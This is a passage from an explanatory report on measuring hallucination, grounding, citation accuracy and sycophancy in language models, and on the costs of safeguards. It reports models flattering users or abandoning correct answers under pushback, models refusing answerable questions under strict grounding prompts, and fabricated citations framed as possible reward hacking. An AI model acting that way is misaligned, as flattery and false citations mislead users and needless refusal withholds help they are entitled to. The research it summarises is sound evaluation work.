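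Models also tend to favour their own writing, so FACTS uses judges from two companies. But FACTS also tests both judges, and in December 2025 they had the second and third highest grounding scores. They may be good at the task, but the scores alone can't rule out bias.

### Citation precision and recall

Citation recall and citation precision measure whether an answer's citations point to the right places, which a groundedness score does not show. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

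Suppose a legal tool answers the request about stolen sunlight with four statements. The first defines theft, with a citation to a decision that supports the definition. The second is that blocking light takes nobody's property, with citations to two decisions that each support it. The third is that a court ruled on solar panels last year, but the cited decision concerns stolen copper. The fourth is that the neighbour could still sue, with no citation. Citations support two of the four statements, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations support their statements, so precision is 75%.

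Either figure is easy to improve by itself. Deleting the citation to the copper decision would raise precision to 100% without adding support for the answer. Attaching every retrieved document to every statement might raise recall, but precision would fall. Deleting the last two statements would bring both figures to 100%, but the user would lose the advice about suing, which may have been correct. A citation test should therefore also check that the answer addresses the request.

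Neither measure shows whether the source is right or whether the model relied on it. They also differ from the passage scores in the FullCite experiments, which compared a model's citations with a list of correct passages.

### Different scores from different questions

In December 2025, FACTS Grounding became part of a suite. FACTS Parametric asks short factual questions that the model must answer from memory. FACTS Search gives every model the same search engine, Brave. A fourth part asks about images, and the overall FACTS Score is the average of the four. These are some of the first results:

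| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% | 75.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% |

Knowing many facts and keeping to a document appear to be fairly separate abilities. For instance, o3 recalled far more facts than Claude 4.5 Opus but was much worse at keeping to a document.

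According to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), by March 2026 GPT-5.2 led on grounding (76.17%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on search (85.56%) and parametric knowledge (78.93%). Each score was about two points above the best from December. Companies have released stronger models since then, so the best scores are probably higher now.

Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on the parametric test and 73.2% on the search test, but the difference does not measure the effect of search, because the tests use different questions that are difficult in different ways. For the parametric test, Cheng and colleagues started with facts that many users had looked up, picked the less common topics and kept only the questions that five open models had all failed. For the search test, they used questions that usually take several steps, such as which of the films written by the creator of *The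 Sopranos* came out first, and removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

The paper's closest approximation to a fair comparison shows a much smaller difference. On one group of search questions, the Gemini models available at the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it. Those were older models, and the questions were about obscure subjects.

Accuracy alone is also not enough to tell how often a model answers incorrectly, because models can decline to answer. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast answered about 16% of the parametric questions correctly, but GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the questions and Grok declined 14.4%, so Grok gave roughly four times as many wrong answers.

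### The same questions with and without the web

*LiveNewsBench* (2026) measures the effect of search by asking models the same questions with and without internet access. The questions are about recent news, most of which the models could not have learned about in training. Switching off internet access lowered accuracy by 17.0 to 74.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Leading models still answered 3.5 to 21.5% of the questions correctly offline, sometimes by inferring what had probably happened. Search should help most with recent news, so the gain would probably be smaller for settled facts.

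An agent that answers correctly after searching may not have found the answer in the search results. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether agents discover answers through search or guess first and then look for confirmation. In one test, the search results exclude documents that support the answer. If an agent still answers correctly, it was probably relying on what it already knew.

Search has a less consistent effect on longer answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. The tested model had to cite a source for each factual claim. A model judge then looked up the sources, reading the full text where it could, and counted a claim as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or did not support the claim.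 For programming, the judge instead failed the whole response if it contained even one command, package or function that does not exist.

| Hallucination rate | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
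| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

Search helped greatly with research and medicine, but it did not reduce GPT-5.2's failure rate in law or Claude's in programming. A model that stated a true fact about a paper but misremembered the title would still have failed, so the high rates without search don't mean that most of the claims were false.

Search reduced faulty references much more than it reduced claims that went beyond their sources. On research questions, it cut the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still went beyond what the source supported. For GPT-5.2, faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while unsupported content fell from 73.8% to 51.6%.

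Part of the gap between the two models may come from the sources they chose. GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results. Claude cited encyclopedias far more often. A model can therefore score better by citing sources that are easier for it to read, even if a specialist would prefer the original paper.

Tests with a single question miss errors that a model repeats or builds on later in a conversation. In *HalluHard*, between 3 and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones. Except in programming, hallucination became more common as conversations went on, apparently because models built on their own mistakes.

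Fan and colleagues also found, using 350 short questions, that models were more likely to abstain when asked about an entirely invented artwork or paper than about a real but obscure one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* had proposed a similar comparison to separate guessing from poor recall. Test questions about made-up names may therefore make a model look more cautious than it is when used by lawyers and scientists, who mostly ask about obscure things that do exist.

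### Measuring sycophancy in both directions

In a common test of factual sycophancy, a tester asks the model questions, disputes its answers and counts how often it abandons a correct one. In a hypothetical example, three models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The tester then disputes every answer, suggesting a wrong answer when the model was right and the correct answer when it was wrong.

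| Model | Right answers kept | Corrections accepted | Correct at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never changes its mind | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70 |
| Always gives in | 0 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 30 |
| Usually judges the challenge well | 63 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 87 |

A test that counts only the right answers a model keeps would give the stubborn model a perfect score, even though that model leaves users with 17 fewer correct answers than the third model. The results from Shapira and colleagues suggest that training a model to pass such a test could make it ignore valid corrections.

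*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that when users disputed answers about mathematics and medicine, models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.66% of cases and from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.52%. The researchers call both kinds of change sycophancy, which seems too broad. A model ought to change its answer when the user points out an arithmetic slip, because that is evidence. If the user only insists, the model may have reached the right answer for a bad reason. A good test therefore has to vary both the reasons the user gives and whether the user is right.

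A test that challenges a system's answers also needs a control, because systems often pick tokens at random and some answers would change if the user merely asked again. Researchers can measure this by replacing the challenge with a neutral request to answer once more, then subtracting the rate of changed answers from the rate after a challenge.

Requests for personal advice usually have no correct answer for a model to keep or abandon, so *ELEPHANT* compares models' replies with people's. Some of its questions come from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Across eleven models, replies protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than human replies did, both on general requests for advice and on posts where forum users had judged the writer to be at fault.

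The comparison depends on which people supply the human answers. Strangers on a forum that exists to pass judgment may be harsher than most people, and harsher than is helpful. As noted earlier, visitors to Chatbot Arena preferred agreement much more than recruited annotators did, which is another reason to doubt that there is one human standard. *ELEPHANT* partly avoids the problem by presenting the same moral conflict from each side. In 48% of cases, models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. That inconsistency is hard to defend even if Reddit is a poor standard, but this measure is also one-sided, since a model that blamed everyone would get a perfect score.

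### Audits of legal, news, medical and research products

Benchmarks mostly test models through an API, while audits test the products customers use, including the search engine, the system prompt and any checks the vendor has added.

Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested legal research tools on just over 200 questions and marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4, which had no legal database, on 43%. Ask Practical Law AI was less reliable than Lexis+ AI despite their similar rates, because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, and more than four in ten of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

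Those figures describe products from 2024, which the vendors have had more than two years to change. *HalluHard* is a partial follow-up, because it took most of its legal questions from the same study. But it tested general models instead of the legal products and left out the questions with false premises, such as the one about Justice Ginsburg's dissent.

The largest audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45%. That figure includes missing attributions, missing context and opinion presented as fact, so it is not a hallucination rate. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. Gemini had significant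 problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

Suzgun and colleagues reported much better results for well-formed news questions, but their accuracy figures measure only whether the chatbot got the answer right. The broadcasters' journalists examined everything in an answer, including its sources, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question on different days. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact reports that its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked the answers to 22 questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the most sensitive civic questions. But some chatbots presented old information as current,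 and several described rules from one part of the UK as though they applied everywhere. One model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether. Auditors who asked each question only once would mark an inconsistent model right or wrong depending on the day.

*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. A model compared each statement with its cited source, and doctors checked the method. Between 50 and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. GPT-4o with web search did better, but about 30% of its statements still lacked support. As in *HalluHard*, a statement could fail this test and still be medically correct.

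Research agents, which search many pages and write long reports, have a similar weakness. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) audited several such products and found that 40 to 80% of their citations were accurate, depending on the product. The reports were also often one-sided on debatable questions. None of these figures measures how often an accurate citation leads to a retracted paper, a danger described earlier.

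### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

According to Fan and colleagues, models in the GPT-5 family hallucinate on only about 1% of claims in LongFact, an older test that requires long answers about well-documented topics. On *HalluHard*, the average rate for GPT-5 with reasoning was 64.8%. Both figures are for models without web search. The rate is higher on *HalluHard* mainly because its questions cover obscure material and require a source for each claim.

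Error rates also depend on whether they are calculated per claim or per response. If each claim has a 3% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, about 26% of responses with ten claims will contain at least one unsupported claim. In the medical study, GPT-4o with search had an error rate of about 30% per statement and nearly 50% per response. *HalluHard*'s averages combine the two units, because its programming results are calculated per response and its other results per claim.

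We can't tell from their hallucination rates on legal questions whether Claude Opus 4.5 with search or Westlaw's tool would serve a lawyer better. Both rates are about 33%, and the questions came partly from the same set, but Claude's rate is a share of claims from conversations with three questions each, while Westlaw's is a share of single answers.

Once researchers publish a test, its questions and answers can end up in training data, and a model may then recall answers it is supposed to find. FACTS keeps about half of its questions private, and Google DeepMind (2025) has put Kaggle, a company that hosts data science competitions, in charge of them. *LiveNewsBench* uses fresh news, but changing the questions makes it harder to compare scores from year to year. Some tests also become too easy. GPT-5 with reasoning and search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions of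 which about 3% are thought to contain errors, so the test can hardly distinguish it from a better system. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* observes that models now master within months some tests that were meant to last for years.

Judge errors distort low rates the most. Suppose 5% of a system's claims are unsupported, and a judge catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the supported claims. The measured rate is

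0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 13.5%

If a safeguard then halved the true rate to 2.5%, the measured rate would fall only to 11.75%, and the developer might conclude that the safeguard had barely worked.

Better evidence can make judges more accurate. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that web search consistently helped models detect hallucinations, though the strongest models gained little. The judge in *HalluHard* agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of judgments about content. But the comparison covered only about 120 claims from ten responses, all about research papers, so the judge's accuracy in law and medicine is less certain. A few tests, such as PhantomFill's forms, need no judge because an ordinary program can count the errors.

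A developer can correct for a judge's errors by having people label a sample of its verdicts. If the sample shows that the judge catches a share *c* of unsupported claims and wrongly flags a share *f* of supported ones, the true rate is approximately

(measured rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

In the example, this gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 5%. The developer needs a separate sample for each version of the system, because a safeguard may remove the obvious errors and leave the ones the judge tends to miss. For someone deciding whether to add a safeguard, a small test like this, using the same questions before and after the change, is more useful than any published rate.

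## Costs in coverage, speed and flexibility

A before-and-after test should also record what the safeguard makes worse. A system restricted to its sources can't use correct knowledge that the sources lack, and extra steps make it slower and more expensive to run. A design that works well for one task can make the system perform much worse on another. People also have to maintain the sources, and users may dislike the answers.

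### Correct knowledge that the system can't use

A strict grounding instruction limits a model to the supplied passages, while a permissive one also lets it use what it already knows. Thakur and colleagues compared the two on a sample of their *Minecraft* questions, giving six open models only the top passage from each search. With a strict prompt from the benchmark *RefusalBench* (2025), the models declined 93 to 99% of the questions that could not be answered from the old wiki, but also 33 to 78% of those that could. With the permissive prompt, they declined only 5 to 19% of the answerable questions. Poor search explains much of the loss in coverage under the strict prompt. The top passage was the one the question was based on only 46% of the time, so a model following the prompt often had to decline.

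Strict grounding can still allow inference. The *RefusalBench* prompt allows common-sense reasoning and basic arithmetic, provided the model uses only facts from the passages. If a contract requires 30 days' notice and a letter shows that notice was given on 3 March, the model can work out that the period ends on 2 April. Requiring an exact quotation for every claim would block that answer, because neither document states the date.

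*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) shows that a model can follow an instruction to use only retrieved passages even when it could answer from memory. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 83.7% of questions about well-known subjects correctly from memory, and 77.6% with retrieved passages under this instruction. When the passages were true but irrelevant, it abstained every time. For example, it could say from memory that Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers, but replied "Not enough information" when the search missed this fact. The test covers one small model and 37 distinct questions, mostly on subjects where a model rarely needs retrieval.

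*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) reports a larger comparison with six commercial models and 125 questions. The models received facts from a knowledge graph, and a program scored their answers from 0 to 1 by how closely their wording matched the correct answer.

| Facts supplied | Supplied facts only | Own knowledge allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |
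| Facts for a different question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| Correct facts | 0.579 | 0.627 |

The permissive prompt helped a model handle the wrong facts only when it already knew the answer. Its score was 0.551 on questions that models could answer unaided and 0.006 on the rest.

The last row matters most to a developer with a good search system, but it is unreliable. The strict prompt also required a fixed answer format, which the scoring program could parse more easily than free prose. In a direct comparison, the strict prompt lowered the score by 0.045 when the program used a backup method for parsing prose and raised it by 0.039 when it did not. Because these opposite results were both statistically significant, Canedo concludes that the experiment cannot measure the effect in the last row.

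Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *MisleadQA* that strictness has a drawback even when the right passage is present. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions with passages that were sometimes true but about the wrong year, place or person, such as California's minimum wage for 2016 when the question asked about 2015. On questions the models could answer unaided, such passages led them to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time. Telling the models to use only passages that applied, and otherwise to abstain, roughly halved this rate, mainly because they abstained far more often. The instruction also lowered accuracy when the correct passage was present.

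A system can recover some of the lost knowledge by putting it in a separate, labelled field. For the sunlight request, the system could report in the sourced part that the search found no supporting decision, and explain in the unsourced part what theft usually requires. The user then knows which part to verify. The label does not stop the model from inventing a case in the unsourced part, so the system should still look up any case named there.

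### Time and money

Most of the delay comes from the models, not the search. *FARSIQA* (2025), which describes a system for questions about Islam, divides response time into three parts:

time = *mN* + *hC* + *R*

Here *N* is the number of tokens the models read and write, *C* is the number of model calls, *m* is the time per token, *h* is the overhead per call, and *R* is the retrieval time. Model computation took about 84% of the time, call overhead 12% and retrieval 4%. The average was 2.21 milliseconds per token, so another 10,000 tokens would add about 22 seconds. The rate will differ on other models and hardware.

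Shortening the input can save a lot of time, depending on how the system shortens it. In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026), a model given full documents took about nine seconds to produce its first token. Extracting short snippets cut this by more than 75%, but having another model write the snippets added as much as 59 seconds. Longer inputs are not always slower. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) found no significant difference in average response time between putting whole documents in the prompt (4.69 seconds) and two kinds of retrieval (5.09 and 5.40 seconds).

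Extra model calls can slow a system more than extra text does. If a separate model judges each of 20 passages before the main model answers, the system needs 21 model runs. *Accelerating Inference of Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Sparse Context Selection* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training one model to judge the passages and answer in a single process. On one set of questions, the model kept about eight of 20 passages on average. It generated text almost twice as fast on a phone as ordinary RAG did, with slightly better accuracy. By contrast, two search agents tested in *LatentRAG* (2026) took about 15 times as long as a single search and answer, and spent about 90% of that time writing out their reasoning and new queries.

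*Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (Chong, 2026) measured how delays add up. Two models answered 24 questions about long regulatory documents, with different steps switched on. One step split the question into several searches. Another checked the finished answer for missing parts and, if it found any, searched again and rewrote the answer. A model judge scored the results.

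| Design | Average time | Quality out of 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basic retrieval | 78 s | 3.60 |
| With question splitting | 115 s | 3.79 |
| With checking | 169 s | 4.31 |
| With both | 238 s | 4.04 |

The extra delays from splitting and checking add up to 128 seconds, which would bring a design with both to 206 seconds, but the measured time was 238. The timings are noisy because each model answered each question only once per design. Adding two more retrieval steps to the slowest design apparently reduced its time to 175 seconds. The effect of checking is clearer: designs with it averaged 210 seconds, compared with 92 for those without. This check looked for missing content rather than unsupported claims, but a groundedness check that triggers rewriting would also cause delays.

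A second call can add little time. In *EvidenT* (2026), one call extracts relevant passages from long documents, an ordinary program matches them to the source text, and another call answers from the short extracts. This took about 12 seconds, compared with 10 for a single call that read everything.

Suppose the system for the sunlight request spends 1 second on rewriting the question, 0.5 on retrieval, 8 on writing the answer and 4 on checking it, for a total of 13.5 seconds. If the answer fails the check, writing and checking another raises the total to 25.5 seconds. If one answer in five fails once, the average is 15.9 seconds, but one request in five takes 25.5.

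Checking the whole answer before showing it also delays the first words the user sees. Many chatbots instead show an answer as the model writes it, which *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) recommends to make the wait feel shorter. In the example, the user would wait 13.5 seconds for the first words instead of about two.

Checking several claims in parallel saves time but not money. A checker that rereads 5,000 tokens of evidence for each of ten claims still processes 50,000 tokens. Giving it less evidence is cheaper but can make it miss errors. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker in a working product that reads documents of up to 32,000 tokens. It detected unsupported answers substantially better than a version that read shortened documents.

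Constrained decoding adds a different kind of delay, because a program has to compile the grammar before the model can use it. A system with one fixed form can compile it once and reuse the result. A system that builds a new list of permitted cases after every search has to compile each list, although a short list takes little work.

### Matching safeguards to tasks

The same safeguard can be essential for one request and harmful for another.

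| Task | Suitable safeguards | What would defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-dose lookup | Approved and dated sources, doses copied by software, abstention when patient details are missing | Filling gaps from the model's memory |
| Literature review | Search, retraction checks, a quotation for each reported finding | Requiring a quotation for every sentence, which would block comparisons between studies |
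| Legal strategy | Case lookup, quotations with their surrounding text, a search for contrary decisions | Allowing only arguments that a court has already accepted |
| Fiction | Fact checks where the writer asks for them | Blocking invented people, quotations or events |
| Emotional support | Checks on medical, legal and other factual claims | Removing the user's feelings from the message, or demanding sources for sympathy |

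Strict grounding suits the dose lookup because a maintained reference work should contain the answer, and a wrong dose can do far more harm than a refusal. If the dose depends on the patient's weight, an ordinary program should do the arithmetic, especially because output constraints can impair a model's reasoning.

Legal work is harder, even when the sources contain the answer. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four models gave fully supported, correct and complete answers 61.0% of the time when the passages contained the answer, and correctly refused 81.9% of the time when the passages did not. Legal strategy can also go beyond the sources, because a lawyer may want to argue for a rule that no court has adopted. The system can still require every cited case to be real and label the argument as new. It should research the question neutrally, then tell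 the model that drafts the argument which side the client is on.

A general assistant can use a router, which is a program or model that sends each request to a suitable system, but routers sometimes choose the wrong one. For example, a novelist who asks for a court decision may want an invented one. If the router sends the request to the system for legal research, the novelist gets an unhelpful refusal. A lawyer whose similar request goes to the system for fiction may get an invented case.

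A structural guarantee covers only the requests that reach the protected system. Suppose that system never cites an invented case, while the unprotected one cites one in 10% of its legal answers. If the router sends 5% of legal questions to the unprotected system, 0.5% of all legal answers will contain an invented case. The designer can reduce this risk by sending doubtful requests to the protected system and letting users change the mode. The software can also look up any case that appears in an answer, whichever system wrote it, unless the user has chosen a fiction mode.

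Routing can also save time. In Chong's experiment, checking raised quality by only 0.09 points on simple questions but by 0.65 on questions that required complete lists, so a router could skip checking for simple ones. Designers should base such rules on tests. Splitting seemed to lower quality by 0.22 points on the questions Chong had written for it and to raise quality by 0.63 on another type. With only two to four questions of each type, these differences could be due to chance, but they don't support a rule of splitting the questions that seem suited to it.

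### The people who maintain and use the system

Someone has to keep the sources correct, and even a small collection can contain errors. Chong's experiment was meant to use five public documents, but the search index also contained internal documents, probably left over from an earlier project. Two of the reference answers used for scoring came from the internal documents, and the system cited these documents in response to three other questions. The recorded page numbers for the correct passages were also wrong for four of the five public documents, probably because newer editions had replaced the files. A court database or medical reference needs the same maintenance on a much larger scale.

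The checking programs need maintenance too. Canedo's program at first gave no credit for correct citations written in the notation of one database format. The bug affected 144 answers, and correcting it raised that format's citation score from 0.686 to 0.839. In a live system, a bug like this would block good answers until someone noticed and fixed it.

Users may also prefer an assistant that agrees with them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions and with instructions to put accuracy first, be mildly sycophantic or be strongly sycophantic. When a user kept defending wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

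Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without instructions. They also rated it less respectful than the other three. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the one without instructions, so developers may gain little by making an already agreeable model more sycophantic.

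In a second experiment, 198 people each used one version to get feedback on their emails. The final drafts, graded by a model, did not differ significantly in quality, so the sycophantic versions did no detectable harm here. But the emails were easy to write, and the feedback may have mattered little.

The study does not show that people prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions had no agreed answer. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone as well as how readily it disagreed, so people may have disliked how it disagreed. If so, the design described earlier, in which one model reaches the factual conclusion and another writes a kind reply around it, might be more popular, though Naveed and Fain did not test it. Acceptance also matters for safety, because a safeguard cannot protect users who switch to a more agreeable product.

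### Whether better models make safeguards unnecessary

Some evidence suggests that safeguards will matter less as models improve. In Hintsanen's small test, an instruction to abstain was enough for GPT-4o but not for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude Fable 5.1 cited thousands of Thai legal sections from memory without inventing one.

But a more accurate model is not necessarily better at refusing the questions it would get wrong. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) found that differences in accuracy explained only about 24% of the variation in how well models' refusals matched the gaps in their knowledge. The table uses detailed results from Thakur and colleagues to compare one older and one newer model from each of three families, without retrieval and after a single search.

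| Model | Correct abstention: no retrieval | Correct abstention: one search | Accuracy: no retrieval | Accuracy: one search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.0% | 71.3% | 20.6% | 64.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 83.3% | 33.4% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 21.0% | 52.3% | 20.6% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.3% | 36.0% | 22.4% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 73.7% | 38.5% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 54.1% | 76.2% |

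Without retrieval, each newer model answered more questions correctly than its predecessor but was less likely to abstain when it should. Retrieval raised correct abstention by about 57 percentage points for the older Gemma model and 77 for the newer one, while the gains for Qwen and Gemini barely changed between generations. Retrieval improved accuracy less in the newer Gemma and Gemini models than in the older ones, but more in the newer Qwen model. These results give some support, in only one family, to the reply that better models make the same safeguard more effective, but they do not show whether its drawbacks also shrink.

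Some safeguards will probably stay useful longer than others as models improve. Looking up whether a court case exists takes so little time that it is worth doing even if models very rarely invent cases. A second model that rejects one good claim in ten is harder to justify once the first model seldom makes mistakes. Retrieval will remain necessary for anything that happened after training, such as a new court ruling, however good models become.

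Developers can learn which safeguards a new model still needs by switching them off one at a time. They should also test combinations, because safeguards can overlap. In Chong's experiment, using tables of contents to find relevant sections raised quality by 0.30 points without the completeness check, but by only about 0.06 with it. Chong treats this overlap as suggestive because it could be due to chance.
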